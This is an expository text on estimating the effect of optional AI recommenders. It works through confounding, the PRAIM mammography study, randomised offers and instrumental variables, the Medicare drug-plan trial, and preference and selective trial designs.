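All of these methods require that no unrecorded confounder remains. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics X, whether the officer consults must be unrelated to how the decision would turn out without advice, Y(0), or with it, Y(1). Statisticians write this as (Y(0), Y(1)) ⟂ D | X, where D marks whether the officer consulted.

The methods also require overlap, meaning that every kind of case includes both consulted and unconsulted examples, or 0 < P(D = 1 | X) < 1. An analyst can check this by counting the examples of each. If officers consult on every hard application and no easy one, the data can't show how they decide hard applications without the recommender. With several characteristics, regression software may still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other kinds of case. In Xu and colleagues' fertility study, no clinician worked both with and without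 the tool, so the study lacked overlap on the characteristic that mattered most, the clinician.

The data can't show that there is no unrecorded confounder. An officer may open the recommendation because a letter in the file reads oddly, and the database probably has no field for that. Adding more fields doesn't always help. The analyst should adjust only for things settled before the officer chose whether to consult. Time spent on the application, for example, may be a result of reading the advice, so adjusting for it could remove part of the effect or introduce a new bias.

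### When the files record difficulty wrongly

Suppose a clerk labels each of the agency's applications as easy or hard and mislabels a random 20% of each kind. The officers judge difficulty for themselves and consult the recommender as before, but the analyst has only the clerk's labels.

| Label | Consulted applications | Right | Unconsulted applications | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
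| Easy | 160 easy, 160 hard | 264 of 320 (82.5%) | 640 easy, 40 hard | 600 of 680 (88.2%) | −5.7 points |
| Hard | 40 easy, 640 hard | 486 of 680 (71.5%) | 160 easy, 160 hard | 240 of 320 (75.0%) | −3.5 points |

Each label covers 1,000 applications, so the stratified estimate is the simple average of the within-label differences, about −4.6 points. Although the labels are right four times out of five, adjusting for them closes only about a quarter of the gap between the naive estimate of −9 and the true effect of +7.5. Among applications labelled easy, half of the consulted ones are really hard, compared with 6% of the unconsulted ones. Most of the selection remains within each label because officers consulted the recommender on hard applications that the clerk had labelled easy.

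Even small error rates do damage:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Stratified estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | +7.5 points |
| 5% | +3.1 points |
| 10% | −0.2 points |
| 20% | −4.6 points |
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | −9.0 points |

With one label in ten wrong, a careful analyst would conclude that a useful recommender does nothing.

The same faulty labels would not bias the comparison if the officers relied on them too. Suppose officers see the label before they open a file and consult on 20% of applications labelled easy and 80% of those labelled hard, regardless of true difficulty. Among applications labelled easy, they are right on 180 of the 200 consulted (90%) and 672 of the 800 unconsulted (84%). Among those labelled hard, they are right on 600 of 800 (75%) and 132 of 200 (66%). The differences of 6 and 9 percentage points average to 7.5, the true effect. An analyst who knows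 exactly what people based their choice on therefore does not need a perfect measure of difficulty.

### A mammography study where radiologists chose

PRAIM, the largest study of AI in breast cancer screening at the time, relied on that kind of knowledge. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, which followed Germany's screening programme for women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In the programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests.

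For each examination, radiologists could choose ordinary software or a viewer with AI support from the company Vara. The viewer gave two kinds of advice. A "normal" tag appeared in the worklist beside examinations that the AI rated as very unlikely to show cancer. A "safety net" alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious, if the AI rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

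Eisemann and colleagues' analysis covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. They assigned an examination to the AI group if at least one radiologist submitted the report from the AI viewer, which put 260,739 women in that group and 201,079 in the control group.

In feedback sessions during the study, radiologists said that the tag sometimes influenced which viewer they used. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which had a tab for going through them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One reason was that suspicious examinations often go to a consensus conference, where annotations from different viewers did not display together properly. Another was that, for part of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once. Because of this switching, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3%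 in the control group.

That gap of six points matters because the tag strongly predicts cancer. Doctors found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 women with a normal tag (0.2 per 1,000) and 2,836 of the 199,763 others (14.2 per 1,000). According to the previous section's bias formula, applied to the control group's rates, the different mix of tags alone lowers detection in the AI group by about 0.75 cancers per 1,000 women, which is more than the raw difference of 0.46 per 1,000 in the AI group's favour.

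### Choosing a new analysis

The original analysis plan had not anticipated this selection. In *Simulation-based selection of a propensity-score weighting approach*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2024) chose a replacement by generating 1,000 artificial datasets for each of five patterns in how radiologists chose a viewer, then trying four regressions on them. The unadjusted regression was clearly biased. The regression with untrimmed inverse probability weights was also biased, probably because some groups of radiologists almost always or almost never used the AI viewer. Trimming the weights nearly removed the bias but left wider intervals. Overlap weighting performed best. Choosing a method on simulated data gives researchers less room to favour a result they like than trying several on the real data. That helps here because Vara funded the study and some of its employees co-wrote it. But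 the simulations could test the methods only against the kinds of selection that the researchers had thought of.

They chose the variables for adjustment with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Its main arrows were:

- use of the AI viewer → cancer detection
- reader set → use of the AI viewer, and reader set → cancer detection
- presence of cancer → AI prediction → use of the AI viewer, and presence of cancer → cancer detection

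A reader set is the two or three radiologists who read an examination. Reader sets differ in how much they use the viewer and in how well they find cancer, so they are a confounder. Nobody knows for certain which women have cancer, so the analysis cannot adjust for cancer directly. In the graph, though, cancer affects the choice of viewer only through the AI prediction, which is whether the examination has a normal tag. Adjusting for the tag blocks that route, just as adjusting for the clerk's label works when officers use the label to decide whether to consult.

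Eisemann and colleagues therefore estimated propensity scores from reader set and AI prediction and used overlap weights. Of the 547 reader sets, 387 had examinations in the AI group and 485 in the control group, so 325 had examinations in both. The other 222 had examinations in only one group, and overlap weighting gives them practically no influence. The result mostly describes radiologists who switched between viewers. It may not hold for those who never used the AI viewer, who would matter most if the programme made it compulsory.

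The published counts also allow stratification by tag alone, which helps to separate the two adjustments:

| Rate per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +7.7% |
| Cancers detected, stratified by tag only | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers detected, weighted for tag and reader set | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
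| Recalls, stratified by tag only | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, weighted for tag and reader set | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The 95% interval for the weighted difference runs from +5.7% to +30.8% for detection and from −6.5% to +1.7% for recalls. The tag explains why the raw figures understate the gain in detection, but not why they show a higher recall rate in the AI group. Correcting for the tag alone makes that group's recall rate look even worse, and the excess disappears only after adjusting for the reader set, that is, for who read the images. Presumably the radiologists who used the AI viewer most already recalled more women, or worked at sites where more women needed recall. Part of the change may also come from overlap weighting, which gives more weight to reader sets that used a mix of the two viewers.

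Detecting more cancers does not necessarily improve health. About 60% of the extra cancers detected (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, with an interval from −4.3% to +21.3%. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check after two to three years whether fewer cancers had surfaced between screenings.

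### Does any bias remain in PRAIM?

Eisemann and colleagues conclude that their findings are "both unbiased and robust". Their evidence supports the second description better than the first.

A placebo analysis replaced use of the AI viewer with a sham intervention that can't affect detection, so the adjusted difference should have been zero. On average it was +0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the test can't rule out a bias up to about two-thirds the size of the reported effect. The true increase in detection would be about 5% rather than 17.6% if the bias were +11.6%, and about 31% if it were −9.9%. The placebo analysis also used the main model's assumptions, so it could not reveal a reason for choosing the viewer that the model left out.

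A radiologist could presumably open an examination in the AI viewer, notice something worrying and finish in the other software to use its zoom. Because the analysis groups examinations by the viewer in which the report was submitted, this would move visible cancers into the control group and make the AI look less useful than it was. Adjusting for the tag would not correct this, since the appearance of the image would affect the choice of viewer directly.

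One imbalance could bias the comparison in the other direction, in favor of the AI group. The AI assessed every examination for a possible alert, including those in the control group. It rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group and 3,140 in the control group as highly suspicious. Assuming none of these also had a normal tag, they make up 37.4 per 1,000 of the AI group's untagged examinations and 33.4 per 1,000 of the control group's. The gap is nearly five times its standard error. If a third of the extra suspicious examinations contained cancer, a hypothetical but not unreasonable figure, the imbalance would add almost 0.6 detected cancers per 1,000 women to the AI group, compared with a reported effect of 1.0. The adjustment for reader set may remove much of this bias. The study's public data release, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography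 screening*, includes the rating for both groups, so other researchers could add it to the propensity score to check how much bias remains.

The control group was also partly exposed to the AI. A radiologist who saw in the worklist that an examination had no normal tag, and then read it in the usual software, already knew part of the AI's recommendation. That knowledge might have made the radiologist look harder, which would raise detection in the control group and hide some of the AI's benefit. It might also have led to extra recalls in the control group, which would make the AI group's recall rate look too good by comparison.

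In 152,970 of the AI group's 260,739 examinations, only one radiologist used the AI viewer, and the other did not see the AI results. The estimate therefore compares double reading with some AI support to double reading with no AI support in the final reading software. Giving both radiologists the viewer could have a larger effect, but it might also lead them to make the same AI-induced mistakes.

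Despite these doubts, the main result held up in many other analyses. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave a 19.0% increase in detection. Trimmed inverse probability weights gave similar results, as did stratification by reader set and tag, so the finding doesn't depend on one weighting formula. But these methods use the same recorded confounders, so if an important one were missing, they would share the resulting error.

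A more informative check also adjusted for age, screening round, breast density and whether a third radiologist supervised. More women in the AI group had dense breasts (36.4% against 31.4%), and detection was higher among such women, so the difference could have inflated the AI group's detection rate. The estimate stayed at 17.6% after adjustment. Neither set of adjustments included the screening date, although Vara updated its AI models three times during the study and radiologists' use of the viewer may also have changed.

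The alerts provide the strongest support for a real effect. Radiologists saw the safety net alert in 2,233 examinations that they had first judged unsuspicious, and changed their minds in 1,077. Those 1,077 examinations led to 541 recalls and 204 confirmed cancers, of which 142 were invasive. The 204 cancers amount to 0.78 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0, and the count doesn't rely on a propensity score.

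Eisemann and colleagues' claim that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers is probably too strong. Another radiologist also read each examination and might have found some of them anyway, and a radiologist who expects an alert may read less carefully the first time. The normal tags may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among normal-tagged examinations, and at the control group's rate they would have found about 36. Subtracting that difference of 16 from the 204 still leaves about 0.7 per 1,000. Some increase in detection therefore seems likely, but its size is less certain than the reported interval suggests, because the interval accounts for sampling error but not bias.

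### Comparison with a randomised trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so neither radiologists' preferences nor the apparent difficulty of an image determined the groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which the cancer detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without (p = 0.052). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later rates of 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase.

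The trial also followed women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The interval cancer result is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish a reduction.

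MASAI and PRAIM both found more cancer with AI, but MASAI does not directly confirm PRAIM's result because the AI did a different job in each. In MASAI, it gave every examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software also marked suspicious findings in the images, and the new arrangement cut the reading workload by 44%. PRAIM kept two readers for every examination and showed its alerts only after a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. The studies also used different software, and MASAI took place in Sweden, which invites women from the age of 40.

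Because of these differences, the two true effects may differ in size. PRAIM's estimate would be in the same direction as MASAI's even if PRAIM's true effect were +5% and confounding supplied the rest of its 17.6%. An estimate of +30% would also be in the same direction. The recall results differed in direction, with MASAI's interim recall rate slightly higher with AI (2.2% against 2.0%) and PRAIM's adjusted rate slightly lower. MASAI makes it more believable that AI can help radiologists find cancer, but it can't show whether adjusting for reader set and tag removed PRAIM's selection bias. A direct test would randomly assign which examinations PRAIM's radiologists read with Vara's viewer.

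### Recording advice that nobody saw

PRAIM's correction was possible only because the software computed a prediction for every examination, including the 201,079 in the control group. If the software had run only when a radiologist opened the AI viewer, the control group would have had no tags, and the analysts could not have measured or adjusted for the gap between 59.4% and 53.3%.

An organisation with an optional recommender can do the same with little effort by computing and storing the recommendation for every case while leaving people free to ignore it. It should store the recommendation from the version in use at the time, because a later version might give different advice. It also needs a separate log of who saw which part of the advice and when. The PRAIM data show whether a radiologist used the AI viewer to report an examination, but not whether a radiologist in the control group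 had already seen the tag.

Stored recommendations let the analyst measure every case in the same way, whether or not an officer consulted the recommender. If they include the recommender's confidence, the agency could use it as a rough label for how difficult each case is. The label would still be imperfect, and as the earlier example shows, adjusting for an imperfect label may do little to correct the comparison if officers respond to something else in the file.

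PRAIM's data also allow a sharper test for leftover bias than a computer-generated placebo. Many of the examinations were neither tagged normal nor rated high enough to trigger an alert. The AI viewer gave almost no advice on these, so after adjustment, detection should be about the same in both groups. A large difference would suggest that the groups still differed in some unrecorded way. The test is imperfect because the absence of a tag is itself a hint and the viewers had different functions, but it uses radiologists' real choices and so could reveal a confounder nobody thought to simulate.

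A stored recommendation doesn't show whether the advice was right. When the AI rated a control examination as suspicious and both radiologists considered it normal, the woman usually had no further tests, so nobody learned at the time whether she had cancer. *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* calls this differential verification, meaning that researchers use different methods to determine whether different people have the disease, and warns that it biases most retrospective studies of AI in screening.

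The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study dealt with the problem by having the AI assess every examination, so radiologists' choices didn't determine which ones it assessed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each examination without the AI's results, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if both had passed it. This design measures what AI adds as an extra reader, but it can't measure how seeing the advice changes a radiologist's own reading, which is the effect that matters for a recommender.

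## What does a randomised offer reveal when people may decline it?

Adjusting for recorded differences fails when people choose on something the files leave out. An organisation can avoid that problem by letting chance decide where the recommender is available, even if it can't control who uses it. Suppose the agency offers the recommender on a random 1,000 of its 2,000 applications and locks it on the rest. Where officers have the offer, they consult as before, on 20% of easy applications and 80% of hard ones. If each group happens to contain 500 easy and 500 hard applications, an audit would find this:

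| Applications | Number | Consulted | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | 1,000 | 500 | 795 (79.5%) |
| Locked | 1,000 | 0 | 750 (75%) |

Offering the advice has an effect of +4.5 points, which understates the effect of the advice when officers read it. Comparing applications for which officers consulted the advice with the others would bring back the selection bias. Angrist, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials*, describe the same dilemma in medicine, where comparing patients by whether they were offered a treatment dilutes its effect because some don't use it, but comparing them by whether they used it introduces selection bias.

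The offer raised the consultation rate from 0% to 50%, so the whole 4.5-point gain in accuracy must have come from the half of the applications where the advice was consulted. Dividing the gain by that share gives the true effect on consulted cases, 4.5 / 0.5 = 9 points. This effect can be calculated without a record of which applications were hard.

### Deriving the ratio

The random offer is an instrument, meaning that it changes how often officers consult the recommender and affects the outcome only through that change. Instruments sometimes arise by accident in ordinary operations, but a random offer is the simplest kind.

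An offer can relate to consulting in four ways. On some applications, the compliers, officers consult if they have the offer and not otherwise. On always-takers they consult either way, and on never-takers they consult in neither case. On defiers they consult only without the offer. The offer changes nothing for always-takers and never-takers, so

- effect of offering = (share of compliers × effect on compliers) − (share of defiers × effect on defiers)
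- difference in consultation rates = share of compliers − share of defiers.

If there are no defiers, dividing the first line by the second leaves the effect on compliers. With Z equal to 1 for offered applications and 0 for the others, D marking consultation and Y the outcome,

effect on compliers = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]).

Economists call this the local average treatment effect. It depends on four conditions.

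The offer has to be assigned at random. If managers offered the recommender to the departments with the weakest officers, the numerator would include the difference in skill, and the division would magnify it.

The offer also has to change how often people consult the recommender. If it raised the consultation rate by only 2 percentage points, a chance difference of 1 point in accuracy would produce an estimated effect of 50 points.

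The offer must affect the outcome only through consultation. Suppose each offer comes with a reminder of the rules, which by itself makes officers 1 point more accurate on every offered application. The effect of offering then rises from 4.5 to 5.5 points, and the ratio from 9 to 11. If officers consulted on only 10% of offered applications, the same reminder would add 10 points to the ratio. Carry-over can bias the ratio downward if what officers learn from the advice also improves their decisions on locked applications.

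Finally, the offer must not push anyone away from consulting. It can't in the agency, because officers have no access without it. But suppose they already had access and the agency added a pop-up to a random half of applications. For every 1,000 applications with the pop-up, it might lead officers to consult on 300 more easy ones and annoy them into skipping the advice on 150 hard ones. They would gain 15 right decisions on the easy ones and lose 15 on the hard ones, so the ratio would be zero even though the advice helps on both kinds.

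An analyst can check whether the consultation rate changed and whether the two groups have similar recorded characteristics. The analyst can't fully verify the other two conditions from the data, so a good design makes them plausible in advance.

### Whose effect is it?

When the control group can't use the recommender, there are no always-takers or defiers. Every case where someone consults it after an offer is therefore a complier, so the ratio is the effect on consulted cases.

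If the control group has access, compliers are only some of the consulted cases. Suppose the pop-up deters nobody from consulting and raises consultation from 20% to 60% on easy applications and from 80% to 90% on hard ones. The overall consultation rate rises from 50% to 75%, accuracy rises from 79.5% to 81%, and the ratio is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 points. The average effect across all consulted cases is 9 points without the prompt and 8 with it. The ratio is lower because four-fifths of the extra consultations were on easy applications, where the recommender helps less. It's the right figure for deciding whether to use prompts, but a poor guide to the recommender's value on the hard applications where officers consult anyway.

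Ota, Hoshino and Otsu (2025), in *Causal Inference with Auxiliary Observations*, treat the restriction to compliers and the need to rule out defiers as limitations, and propose collecting extra variables to estimate effects for larger populations. For many purposes, though, the effect on compliers is useful to know.

The ratio can also make results from different places easier to compare. Suppose one office consults the tool on half its applications and another on a fifth, and advice adds 9 points wherever officers read it. The effects of offering are then 4.5 and 1.8 points, and a manager who saw only those figures might think the tool worked better in the first office. Angrist and Hull (2023), in *Instrumental variables methods reconcile intention to screen effects across pragmatic cancer*, found this pattern at 17 sites in five randomised trials of colorectal cancer screening. The effect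 of offering screening and the share of people who accepted both varied widely between sites, but the ratios were very consistent. The compliers were also demographically similar to the full trial sample.

A recommender's effect may not be so regular. If one office consulted it only on hard applications and another only on easy ones, dividing the effect of the offer by the consultation rate would still give different estimates, 10 points for the first office and 5 for the second.

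### The Medicare drug-plan trial

Older Americans can buy subsidised prescription drug insurance from private companies through Medicare, the public health insurance programme. They may change plans once a year, and few do. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tested an online recommender for this choice during the enrolment period at the end of 2016, when Californians had 22 plans to choose from. They invited 29,451 patients of a large medical group, aged 66 to 85. Of these, 1,185 joined, and a random number generator placed each of them in one of three arms:

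- The 410 people in the expert arm could use a site that imported their prescriptions and listed every plan with its estimated total cost to them and its official quality rating. The site also gave each plan a score out of 100, calculated from the cost and the rating, and marked the top three as recommended.
- The 391 people in the information-only arm could use the same site without the scores or recommendations. It still listed the plans in order of score, so the algorithm had some influence here too.
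- The 384 people in the control arm could log in to a page with a reminder to review their coverage and links to public help, including Medicare's own plan finder.

The trial therefore compares the tool with a pointer to free alternatives, not with no help at all.

In the control arm, 28% of people switched plans. Offering the expert version raised this by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. Since 81% of those offered the tool used it, the effect on users is 0.08 / 0.81, or about 10 points, with a standard error of 5. Dividing by 0.81 increases the estimate and its standard error in the same proportion, so it adds no statistical evidence that the tool works. In the information-only arm, the offer raised switching by 1 point and 80% used the tool. The effect on users is therefore about 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero given a standard error of 5. The difference between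 the two versions is also uncertain (p = 0.10).

The trial meets the conditions for the ratio unusually well. People in the control arm had no access to the tool. Everyone received the same emails and learned which version they had only after logging in, so the assignment could hardly have influenced anyone who did not log in.

### What the naive comparison would have shown

Bundorf and colleagues also made the naive comparison between users and non-users among people who had access to the tool. In the expert arm, the users' switching rate was 27 percentage points higher. Subtracting the tool's effect of 10 points leaves 17 points of selection bias. With the control arm's switching rate of 28%, this implies that about 31% of users would have switched plans without the tool, compared with 14% of non-users. The tool raised the users' rate to about 41%.

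The size and direction of the bias depend on the outcome:

| Outcome in the expert arm | Naive comparison | Effect on users | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plans | +27 points | +10 points | +17 points |
| Very satisfied with the process | +4 points | +10 points | −6 points |
| Spent over an hour choosing | +9 points | +10 points | −1 point |
| Change in expected cost | −$189 | −$116 | −$73 |
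| Chose one of the three top-scored plans | +15 points | +7 points | +8 points |

The naive figures overstate the tool's effect on switching nearly threefold and understate its effect on satisfaction by more than half. Both errors come from the same people using the same tool, so knowing the direction of the bias for one outcome is little help with another. Some of these figures are imprecise, though, such as the naive estimate for satisfaction, which has a standard error of 6 points.

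In the information-only arm, the naive comparison for switching was +19 points, the effect was +2 points and the selection bias was again 17 points. The selection bias should be similar in both arms, because people decided whether to log in before they knew which version they would see. The information-only version would have looked like a success to an organisation without a control group, although almost all of the apparent effect came from who chose to log in.

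The saving of $116 is more direct evidence of a benefit than the rise in switching, but the score may also have changed what people wanted from a plan. *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024), the published version of the study, estimates that people who saw expert advice would pay 14% less for the most popular brand, and 37% less for an extra star of quality, than people who saw only the information. Someone who thinks brand and quality deserve more weight than the algorithm gives them would see less benefit in the saving.

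### Who counts as a user

The 81% usage rate applies to the people who answered the final survey, which supplied the outcomes. Of all 410 people in the expert arm, 289 (70%) logged in. Among those who logged in, 89% answered the survey, compared with 49% of those who didn't log in. The 10-point effect therefore describes users among the respondents. Dividing the 8 points by 70% would give about 11, but this would combine an effect measured among respondents with a login rate for the whole arm, and the survey has no data on how many nonrespondents switched plans.

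Hiding the assignment until people log in also permits a simpler analysis. Those who logged in and found the tool should resemble those who logged in and found only links, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect on users without any division. Bundorf and colleagues report that this gives the same estimates as the ratio. But 78% of the control arm logged in, compared with 70% and 69% of the other two arms. If people didn't know their arm, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 1,000. The reason for the gap is unclear, and it makes the simpler analysis somewhat less reliable. The ratio doesn't use the control arm's logins, so it avoids this problem.

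The agency could copy the design by showing officers a button on every application and revealing the recommendation after a random half of clicks. Officers would click on 1,000 applications and see advice on 500. They would be right on 75% of those and on 66% of the 500 where the button revealed nothing. The difference of 9 points would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with about 3.7 for the same effect under the earlier design, which locked half of all applications. However, officers might stop clicking a button that works only half the time, and the remaining clicks would then no longer represent normal use.

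### The people who never signed up

The ratio covers only people who joined the trial, about 4% of those invited. Bundorf and colleagues had medical records and neighbourhood data for everyone on the list, so they could estimate how those who didn't join might have responded. They used a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method that searches for characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects, and applied the pattern it found among participants to all 29,451 people.

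The predicted rise in switching from offering the expert version averaged 8 points among people who joined and about 11 points among those who didn't. For the information-only version, the averages were 1 and 5 points. People who rarely used their medical group's online records had the largest predicted responses. If these predictions are right, selection on gains was negative at sign-up, meaning that the tool attracted the people whose choices it would change least.

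Bundorf and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to reject a uniform effect, in which case there would be no gains to select on. The predictions also extrapolate a long way. About 31% of the people invited, roughly 9,000, had not used the online records in the previous three years, compared with only about 4% of participants. Predictions for this group therefore rest on some 40 survey respondents spread over three arms. A larger response also doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit. In the expert arm, predicted savings were almost the same for people who joined and people who didn't.

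Polyakova told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that simply offering the tool online would not solve the problem of people with the worst plans. The evidence that users were already active shoppers supports this better than the predictions do, because it comes from comparing randomised groups.

### Letting some people choose and assigning others

A randomised offer can't show what advice would do for people who decline it, or on the applications where officers don't want it. A preference trial adds the missing comparison by randomly assigning participants to three groups, where one gets the treatment, one doesn't, and one chooses. According to *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025), the idea goes back to a 1989 proposal by Rücker and spread first in medicine. Gaines and Kuklinski brought it into political science in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment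 Effects Related to Self‐Selection* (2011), arguing that it improves on an ordinary experiment when people select their own treatment and respond to it differently.

In the agency, a large trial of this kind would give the following results, apart from chance variation:

| Group | Consultation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0% | 75% |
| Free choice | 50% | 79.5% |
| Compulsory | 100% | 82.5% |

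The locked and compulsory groups together give the average effect over all cases, 82.5 − 75 = +7.5 points. The other two effects come from comparing each of those groups with the free-choice group:

- effect where officers would consult = (free choice − locked) / share consulted = 4.5 / 0.5 = +9 points
- effect where officers would decline = (compulsory − free choice) / share declined = 3 / 0.5 = +6 points.

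The first of these is the ratio from the randomised offer. The second uses the same logic, but the instrument is compulsion, which adds consultation for the remaining half of applications. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* (2017) sets out this interpretation and shows that the three groups identify the average effect, the effect on the treated and the effect on the untreated separately.

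The formula works only if advice has the same effect whether people choose it or have it imposed on them. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, call this the assumption of no design effect. Suppose compulsion makes officers resentful, and they gain 2 points less from advice on applications where they would have consulted it anyway. Accuracy in the compulsory group falls to 81.5%, and the formula gives +4 points for the applications where they would have declined advice, although the true effect there is still +6. Comparing the compulsory and free-choice groups is still a fair test of compulsion as a policy, because resentment would be part of that policy too, but it no longer isolates the effect of advice on applications where officers would have declined it.

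Imprecision is a bigger practical obstacle. CRAN's *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the documentation for a software package, includes data from their experiment on political attack ads. Among 233 Democrats, the ads raised ratings of Barack Obama by an estimated 4.2 points on average, with a standard error of 4.5. The estimate was 8.8 for those inclined to choose the ads, with a standard error of 9.3, and 1.0 for the rest, with a standard error of 6.7. In all four analyses of the data, the standard error for those inclined to choose the ads was at least twice that for the average effect.

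The agency would face the same difficulty. If it split its 2,000 applications evenly among the three groups, the 3-point difference between the effects of +9 and +6 would have a standard error of nearly 8 points. A trial would need about 100,000 applications to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

### What people say they would choose

A seemingly easier solution is to ask all participants whether they want the treatment, assign it at random regardless of their answers, and compare its effect among those who said yes with its effect among those who said no. The experiment with optional chatbot conversations described earlier used nearly this design.

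Knox and colleagues warn that what people say they would choose may differ from what they actually choose. If the two differ, the analysis works only if the people who say they want the treatment would have the same average outcomes as those who really would choose it. Suppose the agency's officers want to seem diligent, so they say they would consult on 50% of easy applications when they would really do so on 20%. They answer accurately about the hard ones. The estimated effect on the applications they say they would consult on is about +8.1 points, while the true effect on those they really would consult on is +9.

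In their design, everyone states a preference, and people are then randomly assigned either to receive an option at random or to choose freely. Researchers can use the free-choice group to see how often people act as they said they would, and so test some consequences of taking the stated preferences at face value. If the preferences fail these tests, researchers can calculate a range for the effect instead of a single number, and show how the range widens as they allow stated preferences to be less informative.

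Stated preferences matter most when there are more than two options, since the three-group formulas are enough for two. If officers could choose between the recommender, a colleague's opinion and deciding alone, forcing a random group to use the recommender would mix those who would have asked a colleague with those who would have asked nobody. The free-choice group would show how common each type is, but not how each responds to a treatment it didn't choose. Knox and colleagues faced this problem in an experiment with 3,023 American adults, who could watch a political programme that agreed with their views, one that disagreed, or entertainment.

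### Asking what access is worth

People who choose the recommender may want it badly or only slightly, and a yes-or-no choice doesn't show the difference. In *Selective trials*, Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg (2012) propose experiments that reveal how much participants value a treatment, because its measured effect can depend on effort that experimenters often can't observe. An officer who expects nothing from the recommender may barely read its advice, and a trial full of such officers would understate its effect on someone who takes it seriously. In a selective trial, participants can affect their chance of getting the treatment by showing how much they want it, but experimenters still assign it by lottery.

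Suppose officers bid points for access to the recommender on each application. They bid high on every hard application and low on every easy one, and the lottery grants 80% of high bids and 20% of low ones. If they read the advice whenever they win, they consult it on 800 hard and 200 easy applications, as they did when they chose freely, and the naive comparison is again −9 points. But among equal bids, only chance separates winners from losers, and comparing them gives +10 points for high bids and +5 for low bids. Because the agency set the odds, no unrecorded reason for consulting can bias the result. The agency also learns that its officers bid more where the advice helps more, which a simple lottery would not have shown.

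Srinivasan's design measures how willing people are to accept the treatment by asking for the smallest payment they would take to do so. The experimenter then draws a payment at random, and anyone who asked for less than that amount enters the experiment and receives the amount drawn. The stated figure affects whether people take part but not how much they get, so they have no reason to exaggerate. The experimenter then assigns the treatment at random among those who entered, so researchers can see how its effect varies with the payment people asked for.

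He tested this on advertisements about gun control. An advertisement against gun control reduced support for it among both eager and reluctant viewers. An advertisement in favour had little effect on average, but it made the issue a higher priority for the people most willing to watch advertisements. He calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, separating two groups this way takes a third as much data as a trial with a free-choice group.

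The design also avoids the problem that people's choices depend on the alternative. More officers would choose the recommender over deciding alone than over asking an expert colleague, so the group choosing it would differ between those two trials, as would the average effect in that group. But the design can't measure the effect on those most determined to avoid the treatment, because anyone who asks for a larger payment than the amount drawn stays out of the experiment. This is presumably why most of the 60 people dropped out between Srinivasan's initial sample of 883 and the 823 who entered.

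## How wrong have observational estimates been when an experiment could check them?

A trial that lets people decline the offer also contains an observational study. An analyst can ignore the control group, compare users with non-users as an organisation without a trial would, and then check the result against the experimental estimate. Researchers call this a within-study comparison, and *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) defines bias as the difference between the two estimates.

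The agency's randomised offer allows such a test. Among the offered applications, the naive comparison is again −9 points, but the experiment put the effect on consulted cases at +9. Adjusting for the clerk's faulty difficulty labels and weighting the result to represent consulted applications changes the estimate to −4.2, still about 13 points too low.

### What makes the test fair

An experiment can check an observational estimate only if both measure the same effect on the same outcome for the same people. With perfect difficulty labels, the analyst would estimate +9 points, the true effect on consulted cases. Comparing that with the trial's +4.5, the effect of offering the recommender, would suggest 4.5 points of bias, although the estimate has none.

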